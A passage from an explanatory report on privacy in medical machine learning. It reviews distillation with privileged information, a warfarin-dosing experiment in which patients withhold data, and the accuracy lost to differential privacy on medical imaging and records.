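Provodin and colleagues argue that many reported gains do not come from privileged information. In some earlier experiments, they could close the gap by training the ordinary model for longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant. They found no improvement on four real datasets from health care and other fields. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that students should learn faster from a teacher because its predictions contain more information than yes-or-no labels, but Provodin and colleagues call this a strong assumption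 that rarely holds.

Despite these objections, privileged information could still help with small medical datasets. Both sides agree that it is most likely to help when data are scarce, and a rare disease may have only a few hundred patients.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Yang and colleagues prove that giving the teacher the most predictive features available does not always produce the best student, even in linear models. They also observed this in an experiment with Amazon's search records, where models ranked products by how likely customers were to buy them. The scores in the table are relative to a model trained without distillation, which scores 1.

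| Privileged information | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Product's position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the customer clicked on it | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the customer added it to the basket | 2.292 | 1.073 |

Adding a product to the basket is the strongest sign of a purchase. Using it as a feature produced the best teacher but the worst of these three students, although the students' scores were close. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues created an artificial privileged feature and varied how well it predicted the outcome. As the feature became more predictive, the student first improved and then got worse.

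In the extreme case, the privileged information is the outcome itself. The teacher's predictions then reproduce the outcome, noise included, and the student gains nothing over ordinary training. A medical teacher could come close to this if it used records that mention a move to a hospice to predict death within a year. It would be highly accurate, but the student would mostly learn from it who died rather than who had been at risk.

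Each additional privileged feature also gives the teacher another coefficient to estimate. If the worked example had 50 more privileged features unrelated to the outcome, Yang and colleagues' formula would give the student an error of about 2.27, worse than the 2.22 from ordinary training. Similar problems occur in language models. *PG-SFT* (2026) cites findings that privileged teachers can bias their students and that more privileged information is not always better.

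Sharoni and Sabato prove a related limit for Pechyony and Vapnik's algorithm, which chooses two rules together. One classifies cases from the ordinary features, and the other uses the privileged information to select training cases to ignore, for example because their labels look unreliable. Sharoni and Sabato measure how flexible each type of rule is by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that rules of that type can label in every possible way. For linear rules, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features.

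They show that the algorithm's error guarantee can match that of ordinary training only if

d* ≤ 2.25 · d,

apart from a remainder that becomes negligible as the dimensions or the number of cases grow. In this formula, d is the VC dimension of the ordinary rules and d* that of the privileged ones. With 100 disclosed features and linear rules, d is 101, so d* can be at most about 227. A whole genome or a scan could easily exceed this.

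Sharoni and Sabato also found an error in Pechyony and Vapnik's theory, which assumed that the VC dimension of the two rules together is the sum of their separate dimensions. In their counterexample, two types of rule each have dimension d, but their combined dimension is 3d rather than 2d.

However, the limit concerns worst-case guarantees for one algorithm that minimizes the number of classification errors, so distillation may still work when the teacher sees a genome or a scan. Developers can also compress such data before giving them to the teacher.

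### Medical records over time

The medical evidence is more promising when the privileged information describes the same patient at other times. *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) studied measurements taken between the prediction and the outcome. Its method learns how each measurement depends on the one before and how the outcome depends on the last one. For a new patient, the method needs only the first measurement, from which it predicts each later one in turn and then the outcome.

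For example, suppose a blood test today predicts the result of the same test in six months, which predicts the severity of a disease in a year. Both relationships have a slope of 1 and noise with a variance of 1, and today's test results also have a variance of 1. With 100 patients, a direct estimate of the slope between today's result and the disease's severity has a variance of about 0.020. Estimating the slopes of the two steps separately and multiplying them reduces the variance to about 0.015.

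Karlsson and colleagues prove that, if all the relationships are linear with normally distributed noise, their method is never worse on average than ordinary least squares fitted to the same patients. Unlike the teacher in the worked example, the method needs no additional patients. The gain comes from assuming that today's test affects the outcome only through the later measurements. The method can give biased predictions if that assumption is wrong or the relationships are not linear.

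Distillation offers a compromise. When the teacher uses this method and the student is linear, the student's coefficients are exactly

(1 − λ) × ordinary coefficients + λ × teacher's coefficients.

Developers can therefore choose λ to balance the teacher's possible bias against the greater noise of ordinary training. In tests on one pollution dataset and two clinical ones, the time-series method was generally better than ordinary training, especially with little data, but it was sometimes worse.

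*Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation* (Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues, 2026) uses past mammograms as privileged information. Models that predict breast cancer several years ahead work better with a woman's earlier scans, but a clinic may not have them if she has changed providers or is attending for the first time. The clinic would also lack them if she chose not to share them.

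Five teacher models are trained on women's scan histories, one for each prediction period from one to five years. The student model receives only the current scan, converted into a list of numbers. It predicts the corresponding numbers for earlier scans, then estimates risk from both the real and the predicted numbers. It is trained to match the true outcomes, the earlier scans and the teachers' predictions.

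On CSAW-CC, a dataset of 8,723 women, the student predicted cancer within five years with an AUROC of 0.855. An existing model trained on single scans scored 0.829, and a model that received the full history scored 0.851. A student can match or beat a model with more information because that model may not be the best possible predictor. The student also had a higher five-year AUROC than a model trained on histories but tested without them, scoring 0.794 against 0.759 on a British dataset and 0.791 against 0.769 on a third dataset.

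Distillation mostly helped long-term predictions. For cancer within one year, the student scored 0.920 on CSAW-CC, slightly below the single-scan model's 0.924. The British dataset was an exception, with significant gains at every period. There, removing the history lowered an ordinary model's AUROC by about 2 percentage points for predictions six years ahead and 10 points for eleven years ahead, while the student stayed within about half a point of the full-history model.

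Distillation accounted for only part of the gain, because the student worked best when it both imitated the teachers and predicted the earlier scans. Predicting the scans is a form of imputation, although it produces a list of numbers rather than an image. If a woman had withheld her old mammograms for privacy, the clinic's model would estimate some of what she withheld. The study measured how well the student predicted cancer, but it did not measure how much those estimates reveal.

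### Predicting whether a teacher will help

Bokov and colleagues propose a way to estimate from the training data whether privileged information is worth using, before developers train a student. They separate the information's potential, which is how much better a model could do if it always had the information, from how much of that improvement remains when the model has to work without it.

The potential is measured as the difference between the logarithms of two averages over all the models under consideration, one computed with the privileged information and one without. Both averages give more weight to models that fit the training data well. A larger difference suggests more potential. In an artificial test with eight training points from two overlapping clusters, the privileged information was the cluster that each point came from. Across different degrees of overlap, the measure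 had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual improvement on new data.

The method is not yet a practical test for hospitals. Bokov and colleagues tried it only on small artificial problems, in which the model with privileged information could work without that information and needed no conversion. The calculation may also be difficult for large models. Until there is a reliable test, developers can train an ordinary model on the disclosed features for as long as they train the student, then compare the two on patients whose data was not used to train either model.

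## What did the warfarin experiment show?

Distillation recovered a little over a third of the accuracy that neural networks lost when warfarin patients withheld some of their data. Ordinary networks with fewer features often did as well or better, so much of this gain may have come from correcting poorly trained networks. Distillation gave patients no more privacy than training an ordinary model without the withheld fields.

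### Why warfarin is hard to dose

The dose of warfarin that prevents clots is close to the dose that causes bleeding. Complications from wrong doses are one of the most common reasons for emergency room visits, according to *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019). The right dose also varies widely between patients. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports an average stable dose of 32.3 mg a week among 4,798 patients, with a standard deviation of 17.4 mg.

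Two genes explain much of the variation in the warfarin dose patients need. VKORC1 affects the enzyme that warfarin blocks, and CYP2C9 affects how quickly the body breaks the drug down. Patients with two copies of a common VKORC1 variant need roughly half as much warfarin as patients with none, according to *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026). But known variants in these genes, together with nongenetic factors such as age, explain only about half of the variation, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. Even a model with complete records therefore makes large errors.

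Doctors usually start patients on 5 or 10 mg of warfarin a day. They then measure how long the blood takes to clot and adjust the dose until the result stays within a target range. A model that predicts the stable dose gives them a better starting point, but it doesn't replace the blood tests.

Most research on such models uses data from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which collected records of 6,256 patients from 22 research groups in nine countries. In *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), the consortium built one formula from clinical information alone and another that also used genotype. It tested both on 1,009 patients and counted how many predictions fell within 20% of each patient's stable dose. The table also includes results for a fixed dose of 35 mg a week, from the Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin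 Dosing?* (2009).

| Dose the patient needs | Fixed dose | Clinical formula | Clinical and genetic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 mg a week or less | 0% | 33.3% | 49.4% |
| 49 mg a week or more | 0% | 7.2% | 24.8% |

About 46% of patients needed a dose this low or this high. The fixed dose of 35 mg is wrong for all of them because it is within 20% of the right dose only for patients who need about 29 to 44 mg.

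### How the experiment worked

Celik and colleagues released their study in 2016 and presented it at an IEEE symposium on privacy in 2017. They used 1,877 of the consortium's patients, 1,221 for training and 656 for validation, and averaged the results of ten random splits. Each patient had 33 features in four groups:

- demographics (six features, including race, age and sex)
- background (24 features, including weight, other illnesses and medicines)
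- phenotype (only whether the patient smokes)
- genotype (the patient's variants of CYP2C9 and VKORC1)

The researchers divided the features into four groups and defined eight disclosure profiles. Patients withhold one group in four of the profiles and three groups in the other four. The researchers did not test the six possible profiles in which patients withhold two groups.

The profiles came from gaps in the consortium's data rather than from a survey of what patients want to hide. A field can be missing because a hospital never collected it, so the gaps may be weak evidence of patients' wishes. Patients who withhold a fact may also differ from those who disclose it. If people with a certain illness need unusual doses and tend to hide their medical history, a teacher model trained on patients who disclosed theirs could teach the student model to predict the wrong doses for them.

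For each profile, the researchers trained an ordinary network and a distilled network on the disclosed features. They compared both with two models that received all 33 features: a network of the same design (with a hidden layer of 32 units) and the consortium's linear formula.

It is unclear whether the teacher received every feature, as in the study's diagram, or only the withheld ones, as in its formula. The difference is greatest for patients who withhold only their smoking status, because a teacher built from the formula would have that as its only input.

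### Errors in the predicted dose

The table gives the mean absolute error in milligrams a week and the mean percentage error, which divides each error by the correct dose. An error of 10 mg is 50% for a patient who needs 20 mg and 20% for one who needs 50 mg.

| Data the patient discloses | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Ordinary network, % error | Distilled network, % error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
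| All except demographics | 13.3 mg | 11.4 mg | 44.6% | 39.7% |
| All except background | 11.0 mg | 11.0 mg | 37.1% | 37.0% |
| All except smoking | 14.8 mg | 12.3 mg | 50.4% | 43.5% |
| All except genotype | 16.3 mg | 13.5 mg | 56.5% | 46.8% |
| Demographics only | 12.2 mg | 12.0 mg | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| Background only | 14.3 mg | 13.3 mg | 49.1% | 45.5% |
| Smoking only | 13.3 mg | 13.3 mg | 48.5% | 48.5% |
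| Genotype only | 11.1 mg | 10.9 mg | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Average of the eight profiles | 13.3 mg | 12.2 mg | 45.7% | 42.3% |

With all the features, the network's error was 10.9 mg (36.6%), and the linear formula's was 11.2 mg (39.3%).

Withholding data raised the network's average percentage error from 36.6% to 45.7%, and distillation lowered it to 42.3%. Distillation thus reversed 37% of the increase, or 45% if error is measured in milligrams. It helped most when patients withheld only one group of features, reversing about half of the increase in percentage error. When patients disclosed only one group, it reversed about a sixth.

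Celik and colleagues describe distillation as only 3% worse than having all the patient's data. This figure is the difference in percentage points between the average errors of the distilled networks (42.3%) and the linear formula (39.3%). The network with all the features is a fairer comparison, because it differs from the distilled networks only in its training and inputs. The distilled networks' average error was 5.7 points higher than that network's, or about 16% larger.

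The study also reports that distillation was 13.4% more accurate than linear models that ignore the sensitive data. Distillation reduced the error by 3.4 points compared with ordinary networks that used the same disclosed features.

### Doses that are too low or too high

The researchers counted a predicted dose as safe if it was within 20% of the patient's stable dose.

| Model | Too low | Within 20% | Too high |
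|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, all features | 21.8% | 40.9% | 37.3% |
| Network, all features | 24.9% | 42.3% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary networks, average of the eight profiles | 26.8% | 35.2% | 38.1% |
| Distilled networks, average of the eight profiles | 24.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Distillation recovered about a quarter of the loss in safe predictions. It reduced the share of doses that were too low but not the share that were too high. The distilled network made more errors than the network that had all the features, and nearly all the additional errors were overdoses. The published figures for the full-feature network add up to 101%, so at least one is slightly wrong. Doctors would correct many of these doses after blood tests, and the study did not measure strokes or bleeding.

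Celik and colleagues also say that distillation keeps treatment within the linear model's safety window for 96.1% of patients. The linear formula's predictions were safe for 40.9% of patients and the distilled networks' for 37.0%. The 96.1% is 100% minus the 3.9-point difference between those rates, not the share of patients who would get a safe dose.

### Were the ordinary networks a fair comparison?

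Some of the ordinary networks appear to have been poorly trained, which would make distillation look better by comparison. A well-trained network should not get much worse when given more features, but the ordinary networks with three groups of features had an average percentage error of 47.2%, compared with 44.2% for those with only one group.

An ordinary network that received only genotype had an error of 11.1 mg. One that also received demographics and background had an error of 14.8 mg. Distillation reduced this to 12.3 mg, still higher than the genotype-only network's error.

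An ordinary network with less data also had a lower error than the distilled network in two other profiles. When patients withheld their demographics, the ordinary network with only genotype had an error of 11.1 mg, compared with 11.4 mg for the distilled network. When patients withheld their genotype, an ordinary network with only demographics had an error of 12.2 mg, compared with 13.5 mg. Among the profiles that withhold one group, the distilled network had the lower error only when patients withheld their background, and the difference was 0.1 mg.

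A developer could therefore skip distillation and predict each patient's dose with the best ordinary network that needs only data the patient has disclosed. With the networks in this experiment, the average error would be 12.0 mg, compared with 12.2 mg for distillation. About 37% of predictions would be within 20% of the right dose with either method.

This comparison somewhat favours the ordinary networks, because it uses the best of them, selected after the results were known. But the distilled networks probably had a similar advantage. Celik and colleagues tried values of the imitation parameter λ from 0 to 1 and don't describe a separate group of patients for choosing among them. At λ = 0 the student is an ordinary network, so if they picked the best λ on the validation patients, distillation could hardly look worse than ordinary training.

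Withholding smoking status raised the error by more than the lost information can plausibly explain. A well-trained network without smoking status should do at least as well as the network with all the features would if every patient were recorded as a nonsmoker. Recording patients this way would change the predictions only for smokers, who made up 9% of Liu and colleagues' sample from the same database. If the share was similar here, the error for smokers would have to rise by about 43 mg a week, which is more than the average dose, to raise the average error from 10.9 to 14.8 mg.

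Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data, is a likely cause. A network with 33 inputs and one layer of 32 units has about 1,100 adjustable weights, nearly as many as there were training patients. Imitating a teacher can reduce overfitting even if the teacher is trained on very little information. A teacher given only smoking status would predict almost the same dose for everyone, and mixing its predictions into the training targets would pull the student's predictions towards the average. Developers can get a similar effect without a teacher by penalizing large weights or stopping training earlier.

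But overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because the network with all 33 features had the most weights, yet its error was only 10.9 mg.

Chance may also account for some of the differences. The standard deviation across the ten runs averaged about 1.7 mg, compared with an average gain from distillation of 1.1 mg. If the runs were independent, each ten-run average would be uncertain by about 0.5 mg. The three largest gains, of 1.9 to 2.8 mg, would then probably be real, but gains of 0.2 mg could easily be chance. The uncertainty may be greater because the runs reused many of the same patients.

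### Later evidence

No one seems to have published a replication of the warfarin experiment. However, Barmandah and colleagues tested ordinary models with and without genotype on two versions of the consortium's data. In one version, they trained the models on 1,424 patients, not many more than in Celik and colleagues' study.

| Model | Training patients | Error without genotype | Error with genotype |
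|---|---|---|---|
| Celik and colleagues, ordinary network | 1,221 | 16.3 mg | 10.9 mg |
| Celik and colleagues, distilled network | 1,221 | 13.5 mg | 10.9 mg* |
| Barmandah and colleagues, linear model | 1,424 | 9.5 mg | 8.1 mg |
| Barmandah and colleagues, ordinary network | 1,424 | 9.6 mg | 9.2 mg |
| Barmandah and colleagues, linear model | 4,830 | 10.9 mg | 9.1 mg |
| Barmandah and colleagues, ordinary network | 4,830 | 10.7 mg | 9.0 mg |

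*This is the ordinary network with all the features.

The studies used different patients and features, so their absolute errors are not directly comparable. But withholding genotype raised error by at most 1.8 mg in Barmandah and colleagues' linear models and networks, and by at most about 2.2 mg in the other types of model they tested. In Celik and colleagues' study, it raised error by 5.4 mg in the ordinary network and 2.6 mg in the distilled network. This suggests that better ordinary training could remove much of the loss that distillation was meant to repair.

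The linear models in the warfarin experiment also look weak. Without the withheld features, only 24.1% of their predictions were within 20% of the right dose. Barmandah and colleagues got 34% on their larger dataset by predicting the median dose for everyone. That constant prediction had an average error of 12.3 mg, about the same as the distilled networks' 12.2 mg. However, Celik and colleagues' patients may have been harder to dose.

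A neural network may not have been the best choice for this task. Liu and colleagues compared nine types of model on 100 random splits of the consortium's data. The neural network did worst, with an error of 9.8 mg, compared with 9.3 mg for the linear model and 8.8 mg for the best method, which joins straight-line segments into a curve.

The average error can also hide differences between groups. In Liu and colleagues' study, the linear model's error was 6.2 mg for Asian patients, 10.0 mg for White patients and 12.2 mg for Black patients. The consortium's genetic data omit several variants that affect dosing mainly in people of African ancestry. Barmandah and colleagues describe a trial of 1,015 patients in which African American participants had worse control of their clotting when doctors used genotype to set the dose. African American patients may therefore lose little by withholding their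 genotype, at least when the test omits the variants that affect their dosing. Celik and colleagues did not report how withholding data affected each racial group.

Provodin and colleagues tested generalized distillation on real datasets, two of which resemble the case of a patient who withholds data. The first contained about 260,000 survey responses about heart disease, with social and demographic features such as age and income as the privileged information. The teacher had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.808 for an ordinary network and 0.806 for the student. The second contained health records of about 900,000 Koreans, and the task was to classify smoking and drinking status. The teacher was right 73.1% of the time, while the ordinary network and the student were each right about 69% of the time.

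In both cases, the privileged information was useful, but distillation did not transfer the benefit. However, these datasets are much larger than the warfarin sample, so distillation might still help when there are only about a thousand patients.

### What privacy did patients gain?

The new patient can get a dose without disclosing the withheld features. An ordinary network trained only on the disclosed features offers the same protection, so the only possible advantage of distillation is better accuracy. Distillation also requires developers to use earlier patients' sensitive data, which the ordinary network does not need.

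Celik and colleagues suggest training a new student model if no existing one matches the features a new patient is willing to disclose. This would require keeping earlier patients' data available for training. The clinic could instead use an existing student that ignores some of the disclosed features, but this might make the dose less accurate.

The clinic may still be able to infer what the patient withheld. A patient who withholds only her genotype still discloses her race, which is a proxy for genotype because some variants are much more common in some populations. Her stable dose, once blood tests have established it, is another clue, and Fredrikson and colleagues used it in their model inversion attack. The choice of profile can also be revealing, because the clinic may suspect why a patient asks for the model without questions about sexual assault.

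Celik and colleagues did not test any of these inferences. They measured privacy only by which fields the patient withheld, and ran no attack to check whether the student models revealed anything about the patients whose records trained the teacher model. Their training method added no noise and gave those patients no formal privacy guarantee.

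## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost on medical data?

Differential privacy usually lowers a medical model's accuracy by a few percentage points at an ε of about 10, and often by much more at an ε of about 1. The loss tends to be greatest with small datasets and rare conditions. Developers can avoid much of this loss by starting from a network pretrained on similar images, but those images also come from patients, who often get no protection. In a study of warfarin dosing, adding enough noise to hide patients' genotypes also made the doses more dangerous.

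### How DP-SGD works

A neural network has adjustable weights, often millions of them. In ordinary training, a computer takes a random batch of records and calculates the gradient, a list of how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on those records. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with a new batch. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so leave a recognizable trace in the finished network.

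DP-SGD limits this trace. It calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each record i, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. If the arrow is longer than a fixed limit C, the computer shortens it to C without changing its direction, a step called clipping. With a limit of 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The computer then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total and divides by the batch size B:

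update = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. The noise for each weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ·C, where σ is the noise multiplier. No record can contribute more than C, so noise proportional to C can hide whether any one record was in the training data.

The noise is small for each weight but large in total. With a batch size of 128 and both the clipping limit and the noise multiplier set to 1, the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, but the noise in a network with 49.5 million weights has a length of about 55. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the gradients keep pointing roughly the same way. If developers train only a final layer with 3,845 weights, the noise's length falls to about 0.5.

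Each step uses some of the training data's privacy budget, which is the total ε that the developers allow. The simplest way to track this is to add up the ε of every step, but this greatly overstates the cost. Mohammadi and colleagues give a better approximation, in which T is the number of steps:

total ε ≈ √T × ε per step.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' 2024 study of chest X-rays used about 180,000 steps. If each step had an ε of 0.01, simple addition would give a total ε of 1,800, while the square-root rule would give about 4.

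Privacy loss also adds up across separate rounds of training on the same patients' data. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) trains a medical chatbot first on doctors' answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally on scores for the chatbot's own answers. All three stages use the same collection of conversations, so Bhujel adds their ε values. Three stages with an ε of 3 each would total 9.

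After training with differential privacy, a model can answer any number of queries without using more of the privacy budget, because it no longer needs the patients' records. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this but also warn that repeated queries use up a private model's budget. That warning is correct only for systems that return to the original records or add noise to each answer.

A published ε can also be too low. Developers often train several models to choose settings such as the clipping limit, and each one uses the patients' data and adds to the privacy loss. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) say in *Chasing Your Long Tails* that their ε values leave out this added loss.

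### Why small datasets and rare conditions suffer most

The noise has to hide one record, so its size does not depend on how many other records there are. To publish the number of patients with a condition at ε = 1, a hospital can add noise that changes the count by 1 on average. The published count is then typically off by 0.2% if 500 patients have the condition, and by 20% if 5 do. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is 10 patients, which is twice the true count when 5 patients have the condition.

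In DP-SGD, a small dataset also means that each record appears in more batches. In the 2024 X-ray study, each of the 153,502 training images had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being in a given batch. The same researchers trained a network on abdominal CT scans from only 975 patients, and each patient's scan had a 31% chance of being in a given batch. When records are sampled more often, developers must add more noise or stop training sooner to keep the same ε.

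Clipping causes a further loss of accuracy on rare conditions. A network often makes larger errors on patients unlike most of those it has seen, so their gradients tend to be longer. In a batch of 95 common cases with gradients of length 1 and five rare cases with gradients of length 10, the rare cases account for 34% of the total length before clipping. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 reduces that share to 5%, so the network learns from the rare cases much more slowly.

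Most of the X-ray guarantees in this section cover single images, while the CT guarantee covers whole patients because each had only one scan. To protect patients who have many images, developers would have to sample all of a patient's images together and clip their combined gradient. This is not always possible, because some public datasets don't record which images belong to the same person.

### Results from 74 studies

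Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed studies published up to March 2025 and concluded that models often keep clinically acceptable performance at an ε of about 10, especially in imaging, but often perform substantially worse at an ε of about 1. The table gives some of the results from DP-SGD and related methods.

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Looser guarantee | Stricter guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
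| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.926 (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Close-up photographs of skin | Accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |
| Artificial health records | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.68 (ε = 10) | 0.66 (ε = 1) |
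| Brain waves and sensor readings | Accuracy | 99.3% | not reported | 98.7% (ε = 1) |

The fall from 0.80 to 0.66 comes from a study that used DP-SGD to train a generator of artificial health records, rather than a clinical model directly. The stricter guarantee removed nearly half of the performance above chance. Relaxing ε from 1 to 10 recovered only 0.02, so the guarantee's strictness probably wasn't the main cause of the loss. Clipping or unstable training could also have caused it.

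Other results in the review suggest that small differences in accuracy are not very reliable. In a study of tissue slides, accuracy was 82% without privacy, 78% at ε = 10 and 81% at ε = 2.9. The stricter guarantee, ε = 2.9, requires more noise, which should not improve accuracy, so chance or other differences in training must have affected these figures.

The acceptable accuracy results also depend on a weak privacy guarantee, so it matters how well real attacks work. The studies in the review generally found that private training made membership inference less successful, even at moderate values of ε. Some attacks still worked when the noise was weak or the clipping limit was loose. Few researchers tested an attack at several values of ε, so it is hard to tell how much protection each further loss of accuracy gained.

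Some of the lost accuracy comes from giving up standard training techniques. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using averages over the whole batch, which mixes information from different patients. This prevents DP-SGD from calculating a separate gradient for each record, so developers have to replace batch normalization. They also rarely train on slightly rotated or flipped copies of the images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found in 2024 that using these copies reduced accuracy in private training.

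### Which patients bear the loss

Early results on hospital records were poor. Suriyakumar and colleagues used records of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether a patient would die, would stay more than three days, or would need a drug to raise blood pressure. They also trained a network to recognize 14 labels, mostly diseases, in 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table gives the AUROC for each task. Those for the first three tasks are from linear models.

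| Task | No privacy | Almost no guarantee (ε above 100,000) | Strict guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 (ε = 3.5) |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 (ε = 3.5) |
| Drug to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 (ε = 0.9) |
| Diseases in chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 (ε = 0.8) |

Deaths were much rarer than long stays, and death predictions lost more accuracy at the same ε. More complex models did even worse. A neural network's score for predicting death fell from 0.79 to 0.53, close to chance.

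The X-ray result is weaker evidence about differential privacy than it seems. The network was already performing no better than chance at an ε of about 174,000, which guarantees almost no privacy. The clipping limit, the noise or other training settings must have been badly suited to the task, because later researchers did much better on the same collection of images.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then checked whether differential privacy affected Black patients more than White patients. Standard fairness measures, such as the difference in AUROC between the groups, barely changed. This is weak reassurance, because a model that performs badly for everyone can have small gaps between groups.

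They therefore estimated how much each training patient's record helped or harmed predictions for other patients. Without differential privacy, the records of patients who died helped most in predicting deaths. With a strict privacy guarantee, the records of survivors helped most. For predictions about Black patients, the most helpful records changed from those of other Black patients to those of White patients.

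These changes fit the idea that clipping and noise weaken what a model learns from small groups. But the estimates varied widely between patients, and they measure influence rather than accuracy. With the strict guarantee, White patients' records had a harmful influence, on average, on predictions for Black patients.

In the 2024 imaging study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that the size of a patient group did not determine how much accuracy the group lost under differential privacy. Patients under 30 supplied less than 3% of the training X-rays, but the network was most accurate for them, and their accuracy fell the least.

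| Age | AUROC, no privacy | AUROC, ε = 7.9 | AUROC, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30 to 59 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60 to 69 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70 to 79 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The researchers think that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because they can hold still, breathe in fully and have fewer other conditions. Differential privacy therefore seems to have widened an existing gap between age groups. At the strictest setting, AUROC fell by 0.069 for patients aged 80 and over, compared with 0.052 for those under 30.

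Difficulty may also explain which diagnoses lost the most. At ε = 7.9, the AUROC fell by 0.038 for congestion and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. The loss had almost no correlation with the number of examples of a diagnosis (0.06) and a stronger one with how well the network recognized the diagnosis without differential privacy (0.44). With only eight diagnoses, though, a correlation of 0.44 could easily be chance.

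This is consistent with the argument about small datasets. Even the smallest age group in the X-ray study had 4,279 training images, and it could benefit from what the network learned from the other groups. Noise did more damage on the smaller CT dataset, where the AUROC fell from 0.993 at ε = 8 to 0.868 at ε = 0.3.

Evidence on other groups is limited. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that examined how differential privacy affected different groups of patients, mostly by age and sex. In the study of disordered speech, some age groups lost more accuracy than others. Hardly any researchers looked at groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women.

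### Starting from a trained network

Developers pretrain most medical imaging networks on another large collection of images, then adapt them to the hospital's own data. Pretraining should matter more with differential privacy, because a network that needs only small adjustments can learn them in fewer noisy steps.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained networks of the same design from five starting points, with and without differential privacy, to recognize four conditions and the absence of any finding. The table gives average AUROCs, and its last column covers only the sex or age group with the lowest score in each dataset.

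| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 1 | Worst group, ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Web images without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP-SGD | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| Chest X-rays, without privacy | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |

Without differential privacy, the four pretrained networks performed similarly. At the strictest privacy setting, pretraining on X-rays instead of everyday photographs raised the AUROC by 0.15. The gain was largest on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. On that dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.594 for the network pretrained on photographs, but only from 0.943 to 0.905 for the one pretrained on X-rays.

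One of the five datasets was the NIH collection on which Suriyakumar and colleagues' network had failed. The network pretrained on X-rays scored 0.737 on it with ε up to 1, compared with 0.794 without differential privacy. The two studies used different labels, but the contrast suggests that much of the loss in the earlier study was avoidable.

The comparison still favours X-ray pretraining somewhat, because those networks had already learned to recognize the same five categories on 153,255 images from another hospital. Seven of the 100 private runs produced their best network after the first pass through the new data. All seven had started from X-ray pretraining, and they may have gained little from the hospital's own patients. The researchers also used a lower learning rate when privately training the X-ray-pretrained networks, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

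Pretraining on X-rays helped less when the new hospital was very different. Those X-rays came from emergency patients. When the researchers trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, which came mostly from intensive care, the network pretrained on X-rays scored 0.662 at the strictest privacy setting, compared with 0.674 for the one pretrained on photographs.

Pretraining on X-rays can leave some patients without formal privacy protection. The guarantee of ε up to 1 covers only the images used in the second stage, not the emergency patients' images that the researchers used for ordinary pretraining. The pretraining images in the 2024 X-ray study also have no formal protection. When the researchers used DP-SGD for pretraining too, with an ε of 7.9, the average AUROC at the strictest setting fell from 0.821 to 0.772, which was still higher than with pretraining on photographs or web images.

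Training fewer weights can reduce the accuracy loss further. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. On two datasets, it roughly halved the loss from strict privacy for the network pretrained on X-rays. On the smaller dataset, it raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.925, compared with 0.943 without privacy.

Unlike AUROC, calibration improved under strict privacy. For the network pretrained on X-rays, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 17 percentage points without privacy to 8 with it. The non-private networks may have been badly calibrated because their training gave extra weight to rarer findings, which tends to inflate predicted risks. The private network that started from random weights had the smallest gap, 6 points, although it could hardly tell sick patients from healthy ones.

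### Where the accuracy is lost

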